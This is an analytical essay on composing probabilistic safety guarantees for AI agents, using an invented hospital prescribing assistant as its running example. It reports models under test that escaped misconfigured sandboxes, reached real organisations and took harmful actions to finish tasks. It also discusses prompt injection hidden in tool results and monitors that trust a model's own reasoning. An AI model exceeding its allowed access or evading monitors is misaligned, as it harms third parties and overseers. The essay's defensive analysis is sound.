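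### Three layers for a care-home robot

Bensalem and colleagues want to obtain better figures by arranging an agent's safeguards in a fixed order. In their example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers:

| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | Example |
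|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | The plan follows the caregiver's intent, the rules and ethical limits. | It rejects a plan that leaves out the water. |
| Operational | Once sensor data arrive | The robot acts only inside its operational design domain. | It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. |
| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The robot does not collide with anything or use too much force. | It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor. |

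The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's assumption. The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. The paper gives four formulas for that probability, B1 to B4, and an appendix works them out for invented but plausible rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
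|---|---|---|
| B1 | The sum of the three probabilities, minus 2 | 0.770 |
| B2 | B1, plus the probability of joint failure for each pair of layers | 0.830 |
| B3 | 1 minus the probability that at least one layer fails | 0.826 |
| B4 | The user layer's probability, times the operational layer's when the user layer has succeeded, times the functional layer's when both have succeeded | 0.857 |

B1 is the guaranteed minimum from the previous calculation. The paper also presents B2 as a minimum, but B2 exceeds B3, which is exact. B2 is too high because it counts plans as safe when all three layers fail on them. B1 subtracts each such plan three times, once for each layer, and B2 adds it back three times, once for each pair of layers. The appendix gives the probability of such a plan as 0.004, which is the difference between B2 and B3. Adding back only two of the three pairs, at 0.02 each, would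 give a valid minimum of 0.810.

B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree, but the appendix uses inconsistent inputs for them. B4 uses a 94 per cent success rate for the operational layer on plans that the user layer handled correctly. Together with the layers' separate rates, this implies that both layers fail on 4.3 per cent of plans, but B2 and B3 use 2 per cent. With 2 per cent throughout, B4 would also come to 0.826. That is about four points above the 0.787 given by simple multiplication, rather than the seven that the appendix reports.

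The rates come from quite different systems. The support for 0.95, for instance, includes a safeguard for web agents that recalled 90.1 per cent of the relevant rules. The paper calls its numbers illustrative and its formulas a target for certification, not yet usable certificates. Strengthening one layer can sometimes make up for a weakness in another, although the paper claims it never does. If the operational layer dropped from 0.90 to 0.88, raising the user layer to 0.97 would restore B1 to 0.770. The claim does hold for the paper's own example, in which the operational layer drops to 0.75.

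B4 is still the most useful of the four because it specifies what to measure. Testers should test each layer on the plans that earlier layers passed, not on a separate collection of examples. Whoever replaces the language model has to measure these rates again.

### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified layers. They start from three requirements. First, someone must approve the purpose of a plan before the robot observes the world, because physical actions are often irreversible. Second, certifying that the surroundings are suitable requires sensor data, which exist only once the robot observes them. Third, certifying that the robot moves safely requires its actual path, which exists only once it moves. They argue that a design with two layers must either break one of these requirements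 or implicitly contain the missing layer.

The words "in disguise" make the claim very hard to refute, because a single program that made the three checks in order would count as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues accept that single-layer certification is possible under some definitions. Their better argument is that outsiders cannot measure or audit steps hidden inside one program. This is a good reason to make the steps visible, but it does not show that three separate layers are necessary.

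Their first requirement is also stricter than its reason justifies. Irreversible actions need approval before the robot takes them, but the robot can often look first. It may have to, since the plan alone doesn't show whether a particular resident is asleep. Getting approval before looking matters when looking is itself harmful, as with a camera in a bathroom, another of the paper's examples.

The right number of layers also depends on the system. The prescribing assistant moves nothing, so it does not need a functional layer that limits speed and force. Agents that message one another may need the additional layer that Bensalem and colleagues propose, which traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. They also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent for safety, and results were much worse for behaviour than for content. They acknowledge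 that this is consistent with their argument but does not prove it.

Bensalem and colleagues respond to four alternative views. One is that it would be better to train a model to be safe from end to end. They regard training and contracts as complementary, but leave open whether training could eventually replace contracts. Another is that guarantees should be yes-or-no. They prefer such guarantees where they are achievable, but consider them unrealistic for a whole system because both language models and sensors are unpredictable.

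The paper largely concedes the remaining two points. Three checks take time, so the proposal suits only agents that plan slowly enough to wait for them. A layer could also be perfectly safe by blocking every action. The paper cites VeriGuard, which reduced successful attacks to almost zero without making its agent much less useful, but the paper offers no theory of how to balance safety against usefulness.

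### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes probabilistic contracts for separately built agents. A contract lists what must be true at the start, rules about the agent's state and actions, and steps for recovering from a breach. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a spending limit, but may briefly break a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone.

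The numbers p, δ and k describe how well the agent keeps its contract. With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule for the whole session. Also with probability at least p, whenever it breaks more than a fraction δ of its soft rules, it brings that fraction back to δ or less within k steps.

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with the example of an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, the agent gets through 100 steps without a breach only 36.6 per cent of the time. If it recovers from 95 per cent of its breaches, the probability of an unrepaired breach over those steps is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 per cent. But recovery cannot help with a hard rule, which must never be breached, or with a dose that a nurse has already given.

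Two agents can work in sequence under four conditions:

- Interface: The second agent accepts the type of output that the first one produces.
- Discharge: The first agent's output, together with a condition on the handoff, makes the second agent's starting conditions true.
- Consistent rules: The first agent may not do anything that the second agent's rules prohibit.
- Safe recovery: After the first agent has recovered from a breach, the second agent's starting conditions still hold.

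An integrator could easily overlook safe recovery. If the hospital's filter deleted the whole paragraph around a suspicious sentence, it might also delete allergy information that the language model needed.

Bhardwaj multiplies the two agents' probabilities by the probability of a proper handoff to get a minimum probability for the pair. This requires a fifth condition, that given a proper handoff, the second agent's chance of keeping its contract does not depend on whether the first agent kept its own. Suppliers who test their agents separately need this condition, but a team that has tested the second agent on the first one's successful handoffs can use the measured rate instead, as in B4.

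The experiments covered 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors, on a benchmark of 200 scenarios. Agents with contracts kept their hard rules in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, and the checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. The software also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft breaches per session that went unnoticed in agents without contracts. This comparison provides little evidence about safety, since an agent without a contract has no rules to check its behaviour against. The most advanced models recovered every time, but the lowest recovery rate was 17 per cent. At that rate, Bhardwaj's formula gives a guarantee of 17 per cent for 100 steps, instead of 95.

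### Failures that happen together

The danger of assuming independence depends on what it takes to cause harm. Suppose two parts each fail on 10 per cent of questions:

| Both fail | At least one fails | Both work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% (independent) | 19% | 81% |
| 5% | 15% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

When the parts fail together more often than chance would produce (positive correlation), their failures affect fewer questions in total. If the system needs both parts, the 81 per cent success rate calculated by assuming independence is therefore an underestimate. If harm occurs only when both parts fail, the same assumption underestimates the risk. It gives harm on 1 per cent of questions, when the true figure could be ten times as high.

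Negative correlation reverses both conclusions. With three or more parts, positive correlation between every pair is not enough to ensure that multiplying their success probabilities doesn't overstate the chance that all of them succeed. Each part must also be more likely to succeed when all the others do.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) was the first to test the fifth condition. It ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks through pairs of agents, in which one agent handed its work to the other, and ordinary programs scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association between their failures. Using a model from another vendor did not significantly reduce it further, although the researchers had predicted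 that it would.

The models were small by current standards, and their answers were limited to 160 tokens, roughly 120 words. The second agent may also have failed because the first gave it bad work, so the 90 per cent does not measure shared blind spots alone. The comparison between models is better evidence of these, because the researchers changed only the second agent's model. If the same overlap applied to two safeguards that each failed 10 per cent of the time, both would fail together about 9.5 per cent of the time, and the second would add almost no protection.

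Correlated failures weaken some backup arrangements less than this. Bhardwaj and colleagues also consider three agents, each with a success rate of 61 per cent, of which two must succeed. The group fails about 34 per cent of the time if the agents are independent, and might fail about 37 per cent of the time with correlations like those they measured. They present this as an illustration, since correlations between pairs do not determine the failure rate for all three.

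Correlation matters for the care-home robot too, because several of its layers may rely on one language model. Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence would then make the estimate too pessimistic, which is correct for their definition of safety because it requires all three layers to succeed. They also warn in their appendix that the true risk rises as layers fail together more often, but if each layer's own failure rate stays the same, this is true only where harm requires several layers to fail. Their layers are mostly not backups for one another, since a robot can enter a forbidden room without bumping into anything.

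The prescribing assistant contains both arrangements. A correct dose requires the retriever, the model and the calculator all to work, so if their failures tend to occur together, multiplying their success rates would underestimate the chance of a correct dose. A hidden instruction does harm only if the filter misses it and the model obeys it. Suppose the filter misses 2 per cent of such instructions and the model, tested without the filter, obeys 5 per cent. If the two failures were independent, the risk would be 0.1 per cent per instruction, but the two rates alone guarantee only that it is at most 2 per cent.

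The risk is probably closer to 2 per cent if the filter runs on the same language model, because wording that gets past the filter may well work on the model too. Even with different models, the instructions that get past the filter are likely to be the best disguised. The team should therefore test the model on the instructions the filter missed. To collect 200 of them, it would have to plant about 10,000 instructions.

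### The Composable Assurance Framework

Some developers change their models and data too often to redo such calculations by hand. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes to automate them with the Composable Assurance Framework, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. Each test result becomes a record with six fields, which a program can combine with other records before deciding whether to allow a release. Zhao's example is an image classifier:

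| Field | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to small, deliberate changes to an image |
| Description | The same property explained in words |
| Metric | Accuracy under a standard set of attacks |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A checksum of the model and a link to the test log |
| Context | The type of model, the image collection and the software version |

The checksum ties each result to one exact version of the model, which is a stronger link than the version names in the hospital's register provide. But the record does not include who must ensure that the context holds or when someone should review it.

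Three kinds of rule apply to these records. Propagation rules calculate what happens to a property when a component changes. For example, a data set may have a yes-or-no record that it is free of personal information. Training a model on that data set adds the risk that the model memorises its training data, which the record does not cover. Zhao's rule therefore replaces the record with a score for how well the trained model resists attempts to find out what was in that data. Aggregation rules combine the values of several components. Dependency rules make one claim valid only if others are, so that developers can change the definition of a property in one place.

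Zhao's case study is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents at an accuracy of 0.95, and its owners add 2,000 at 0.80. A propagation rule takes the weighted average, 0.92. This is correct for a document picked at random, but if most users ask about the new material, the accuracy they experience will be closer to 0.80. Later stages check that training finished properly and monitor the chatbot's error rate in use. The study illustrates the workflow, but Zhao reports no measurements of the prototype's performance.

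Under one example of a dependency rule, a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents counts as truthful if its documents are accurate and its retriever finds the relevant ones often enough. The chatbot would pass even if its language model ignored a correct passage. The rule also turns rates into yes-or-no verdicts. If the documents were right for 92 per cent of questions and the retriever worked for 90 per cent, each could pass its own threshold, but both would be guaranteed to hold together for only 82 per cent of questions.

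The aggregation example has a similar problem. Zhao combines two models with robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6 into a group that votes, and calls it conservative to give the group the lower value, 0.6. Whether it is depends on how the group uses the votes:

| What the group needs | Guaranteed | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| At least one right | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

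If both models must be right, 0.6 is the highest possible probability of success, not a lower bound. Adding a third model may not help. Suppose three models are each right 60 per cent of the time and the majority decides. All three could be right on the same 40 per cent of questions, with only one right on each of the others. The majority would then be right just 40 per cent of the time, although the minimum rule would still give 0.6.

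The framework also has no rule for comparing the contexts of the records it combines. For the hospital's filter and language model, the minimum rule would give 0.95, the lower of 0.98 and 0.95, although one rate applies to English documents and the other to adults, and the two contracts together guarantee sound drafts for only 68 per cent of the hospital's questions. Since Zhao already stores the context in machine-readable form, a developer could add a rule that rejects incompatible contexts and narrows the combined claim to the conditions that all the records share.

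### Dependent steps and changing use

All these calculations start from measured rates, which are uncertain. If a team tests 1,000 independent questions and finds no failures, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 99.7 per cent. If the questions instead came from 50 long conversations, an early misunderstanding could make all the later answers in that conversation wrong. In the worst case, the team has only 50 independent results, and the minimum success rate it can claim with the same confidence falls to about 94 per cent.

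Language-model agents are prone to this because each step depends on the text of earlier steps. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that allow some dependence, but found none that also handles different kinds of layers and failures caused by a shared model.

If a team can run the whole system, the simplest remedy is to measure how often it succeeds from start to finish. Otherwise, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend measuring how often groups of components succeed on the same tasks. They did this for four components on 717 tasks. With rates for single components and pairs, they could guarantee that all four succeeded at least 24.6 per cent of the time. Including the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2 per cent. Both remedies still require the tasks to be independent of one another.

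A team might instead fit a standard statistical model of how failures coincide, but more data can then make a wrong answer look more certain. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which three components each succeed 60 per cent of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5 per cent of the time. Under a common model, all three succeed together 39.2 per cent of the time, but in a real system with the same rates the figure could be only 33.0 per cent. Further data on single components and pairs would narrow the margin of error around 39.2 without revealing the mistake.

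A change in use can make an accurate rate out of date. Suppose the hospital's filter works on 99 per cent of typed letters and 80 per cent of scanned ones. If scans rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the letters, its overall success rate falls from 97.1 to 91.4 per cent with no change to the filter. Attackers can cause a much larger shift because they choose their inputs. In one study that Bensalem and colleagues cite, leading language models failed to detect 12 per cent of requests outside their intended domain, and 71 per cent when those requests were deliberately disguised.

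Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components that the team tested. They also offer a test for teams that watch the results as they arrive and stop when the success rate looks good enough. Stopping this way would make an ordinary test unreliable, but their test keeps the chance of a false certificate below 5 per cent however often the team looks, and it allows the tasks to depend on one another. Once issued, however, a certificate stays valid despite later failures, as it did through 340 failures in a row in one check. The certificate is evidence that the success rate was above the required level at some point during the test, so a hospital could hold a valid certificate for an assistant that had since stopped working.

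## Noticing when an assumption stops holding

Suppose the hospital's dose calculator works out a dose for a 15-year-old. It applies its formula correctly, but the supplier guarantees correct doses only for adults. This doesn't break the contract, but the hospital no longer has an argument that the dose is safe. A wrong dose for an adult would have broken the supplier's guarantee.

A doctor might not be able to tell a broken guarantee from a failed assumption, but the two need different responses. If a component breaks its guarantee, the team can stop using it and send the faulty output to its supplier. If an assumption fails, the supplier may have nothing to repair, and a spare copy of the component would behave the same way, as on Ariane 5. The hospital's team would have to restore the assumed condition, restrict what the assistant does, or find evidence that the component is safe without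 that condition.

A failed assumption also casts doubt on past results. The team can check logged adult doses against the calculator's guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover children's doses. The team therefore has to find out when the assumption failed and review everything the component has produced since, including results that look right. Claims about other components may also stop holding. For example, the filter doesn't protect the language model when a letter is in Spanish.

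### How ContrAgent tells the two apart

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built to check agents' tool calls, gives a different verdict for each kind of contract breach. It records a session as a trace, an ordered list of the agent's actions, with each tool's result added to the record of its call. Some of its tests check the agent's own choices, such as which tool it calls and with what values. Others check the environment, which includes tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions. A contract's assumption may use only environment tests, while its guarantee may use both kinds.

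As the trace grows, ContrAgent works out whether any continuation could still satisfy the assumption and the guarantee:

| Verdict | When it applies | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | No continuation can satisfy the assumption. | The contract no longer applies. |
| FAIL | The assumption may still hold, but no continuation can satisfy the guarantee. | The agent has broken its contract. |
| ACTIVE | In all other cases | Neither breach is final. |

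The verdict can be ACTIVE before the agent has done everything it should. For example, if a contract requires a confirmation after every refund, the verdict stays ACTIVE while a confirmation is outstanding and becomes FAIL if the session ends without one.

The shop's refund contract sets a limit of $42. The agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50. Nothing it does later could make that refund acceptable, so the verdict is FAIL and ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves.

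That contract assumes nothing about the environment. In another example from Xiao and colleagues, the contract requires the agent to keep refunds within an authorised limit and assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information. If that information is invalid, the verdict is IDLE, because the agent has no valid limit to follow. ContrAgent can block events in this case too, and can withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this does not undo anything the tool has already done.

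The definitions can mislead someone investigating a recorded session, because IDLE overrides FAIL regardless of which came first. Suppose the agent refunds too much at 10:00 and the policy service breaks down at 10:20. If the contract assumes that the service works throughout the session, the final verdict is IDLE, even though the service was working when the agent overpaid. Investigators should therefore keep the verdict after each action as well as the final one.

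### What the experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had to complete tasks that the written procedures allowed and refuse those they prohibited.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
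|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent, although the agent completed fewer permitted tasks.

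The contracts did less well on recorded unsafe sessions from 23 models, catching about 75 per cent of the 5,435 sessions. The researchers found almost no errors in how ContrAgent read the traces, and attributed the misses to behaviour that the contracts did not cover.

Another benchmark, AgentDojo, hides instructions in emails and other tool results. In recorded runs from 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent, using information about each task's legitimate targets that a real office might not have. A version with contracts drawn from the recorded attacks reached 1.7 per cent, but that figure comes from testing on those same attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the version would handle new ones. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call.

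On the 571 records of R-Judge, which tests whether a reviewer can recognise unsafe behaviour afterwards, ContrAgent had an F1 score of 0.918, compared with about 0.89 for people. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the field, but never without breaking a rule. Much of this result was due to one rule, which barred the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude succeeded in all four attempts with no violations at 19 to 59 per cent of tasks.

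These experiments measure how well ContrAgent catches an agent's bad actions, but not how reliably it recognises a failed assumption, which matters just as much to an integrator. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately. If the policy service sent a wrong limit in the correct format, a format check would miss the error.

### Falling back to a weaker guarantee

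A system that blocks every answer when an assumption fails could leave a doctor without useful information. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for systems whose parts may join or change in operation. For example, a farmer may connect a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers, neither of which knows which machines the farmer will connect.

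Before release, engineers write a ConSert for each component, which lists several possible guarantees and attaches a logical condition to each. The condition combines demands on other components with facts that the component can check while it runs. An assessor can examine all these combinations in advance. In operation, the system evaluates the conditions, starting with the components that depend on no others, to work out which guarantees currently hold. If a demand is not met, the system can fall back to a weaker guarantee that does not need it. Sljivo's weak contracts also depend on conditions, but the integrator of the wheel loader selected the applicable contract during development, whereas a system with ConSerts repeats the selection in operation.

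For the invented prescribing assistant, suppose the team has built the program that reads the patient's weight and its unit from the record. It could then define four levels:

| What the doctor receives | Conditions checked for each question |
|---|---|
| A draft recommendation with a dose | All the conditions below, and the record gives a weight with its unit. |
| A draft recommendation without a dose | The condition below, and all text has the filter's stamp, every document is in English and the patient is an adult. |
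| Approved guideline passages without a draft | Every guideline file matches the medicines committee's current list. |
| Advice to call the pharmacist | None |

A doctor now asks about a 54-year-old whose record contains a letter in Spanish. The language detector flags the letter, so the platform offers neither kind of draft. The guideline files match the committee's list, so the platform shows the approved passages and explains why there is no recommendation. Of the hospital's 1,000 weekly questions, the 260 that concern children or involve another language would get at most the approved passages.

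The fallback depends on the detector. Sixty questions a week concern adults with a document in another language. If the detector misses one in 20 of these, about three a week will still get a draft that the filter's guarantee doesn't cover. The detector is a new component, so the team has to record its assumptions too, such as how much text it needs to identify a language.

A weaker guarantee is not automatically safe. The retriever may still miss the kidney warning, or a doctor may apply a passage about adults to a child. The team therefore needs a safety argument for each level. It also needs one for the change between levels, because a doctor in a hurry may not notice that the dose is missing.

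Adler and Klaes, also at Fraunhofer IESE, describe the Digital Dependability Identity, a format that links a formal assurance case to the hazard analysis and system models behind it. After a fallback, these links could help the team find out why the failed condition mattered.

### Test environments with an open internet connection

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and later Google disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations after someone misconfigured the test environment. In Anthropic's tests, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure the model's full abilities, so their safety depended heavily on the assumption that the environment had no internet access.

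Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Meta said in a statement reported by CTV News that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model access. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August and names the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

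Anthropic's explanation suggests the two companies had not agreed on who would make sure the connection was closed. A register entry with an agreed owner might have exposed this before the tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that several leading developers used the same evaluator, so one mistake there could affect them all.

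#### How long the breach went unnoticed

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, and found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. The Office of Representative Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

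A fourth incident had happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the disclosure to 9 September. The first review had covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

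Irregular explains that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs were also full of simulated attacks, which made a real one hard to recognise. It would have been much easier to check the assumption directly by testing the connection before each run. Anthropic agrees that carefully checking every internet path could have revealed the problem sooner. But a check before the run would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

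The environment also relied on the assumption that no real company had the fictional company's name. Irregular usually checked such names but missed a little-known website. Even a correct check can go out of date, because someone may later register a website under the same name. Irregular therefore wants to repeat the check before each run.

#### What Anthropic changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look elsewhere. Anthropic's own new monitor blocks escape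 attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". This replaces a claim about the world with a rule, the same distinction as in Jackson's escalator example. If the connection is open, the rule is still valid, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that the systems it finds are simulated.

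In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and would take harmful actions to finish a task. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed such behaviour about 30 per cent of the time. A team that finds a failed assumption should still examine the component, because both may have contributed to the harm.

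### Changes that should reopen the case

Many assumptions fail because somebody changes the system or the way people use it. The hospital can often catch these changes before they take effect, for instance by having the platform refuse any model version or tool that is not on an approved list. Its register should name the events that require a review:

| Change | What the team should check | Entries affected first |
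|---|---|---|
| New model version | Whether the model still resists the instructions that the filter misses, and whether earlier success rates still apply | M1, M2 |
| New tool | Whether its output can reach the model without passing through the filter | F1 |
| New data source | Languages, units, file formats and who approved the documents | F2, R1, C2 |
| New users | Which patients they treat, how they use the answers and what access they have | M2, C1, P1 |

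A review can start with the claims that depend on the assumption that no longer holds. If a children's ward asks for access, the team can leave the filter's test reports alone and begin with every claim that depends on the patient being an adult. A new model takes more work, because the team has to repeat the tests of the model and of any component that its supplier tested with the old version.

Small changes can add up to a large one. If the assistant is extended to one more clinic each month, no single addition might seem to justify a review, but after a year it could be serving quite a different group of patients. The team should compare the current system with the one it last approved, not only with last month's version. The team also needs to set review dates, like the Common Criteria's age limits on attack results.

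### Conditions that no internal monitor can observe

A monitor can use only the information it receives. The prescribing assistant cannot weigh the patient, so if a nurse enters a plausible weight for the wrong person, every component may still report that its conditions hold. The assistant can also record that a doctor opened a passage, but not whether the doctor understood it.

Some monitors, such as the log that the hospital's administrators control, share a weakness with the thing they monitor. A filter's log, for example, omits any text that bypassed the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the number of texts the model received with the number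 the filter screened, using records kept outside the filter.

A monitor can also adopt a model's mistaken description of its environment. Anthropic tested new monitors that read transcripts after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors relied on the model's reasoning, which treated the environment as simulated, so they detected no real harm. A test of the network connection would not have depended on what the model wrote.

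For conditions like these, the hospital needs evidence from outside the assistant. A pharmacist could compare a sample of recommendations with the patients' charts and, where possible, check patients' weights at the bedside. The team could also ask doctors how they used the answers. With monthly checks, a failed assumption can go unnoticed for a month, so the team has to decide how many recommendations it is willing to review afterwards.
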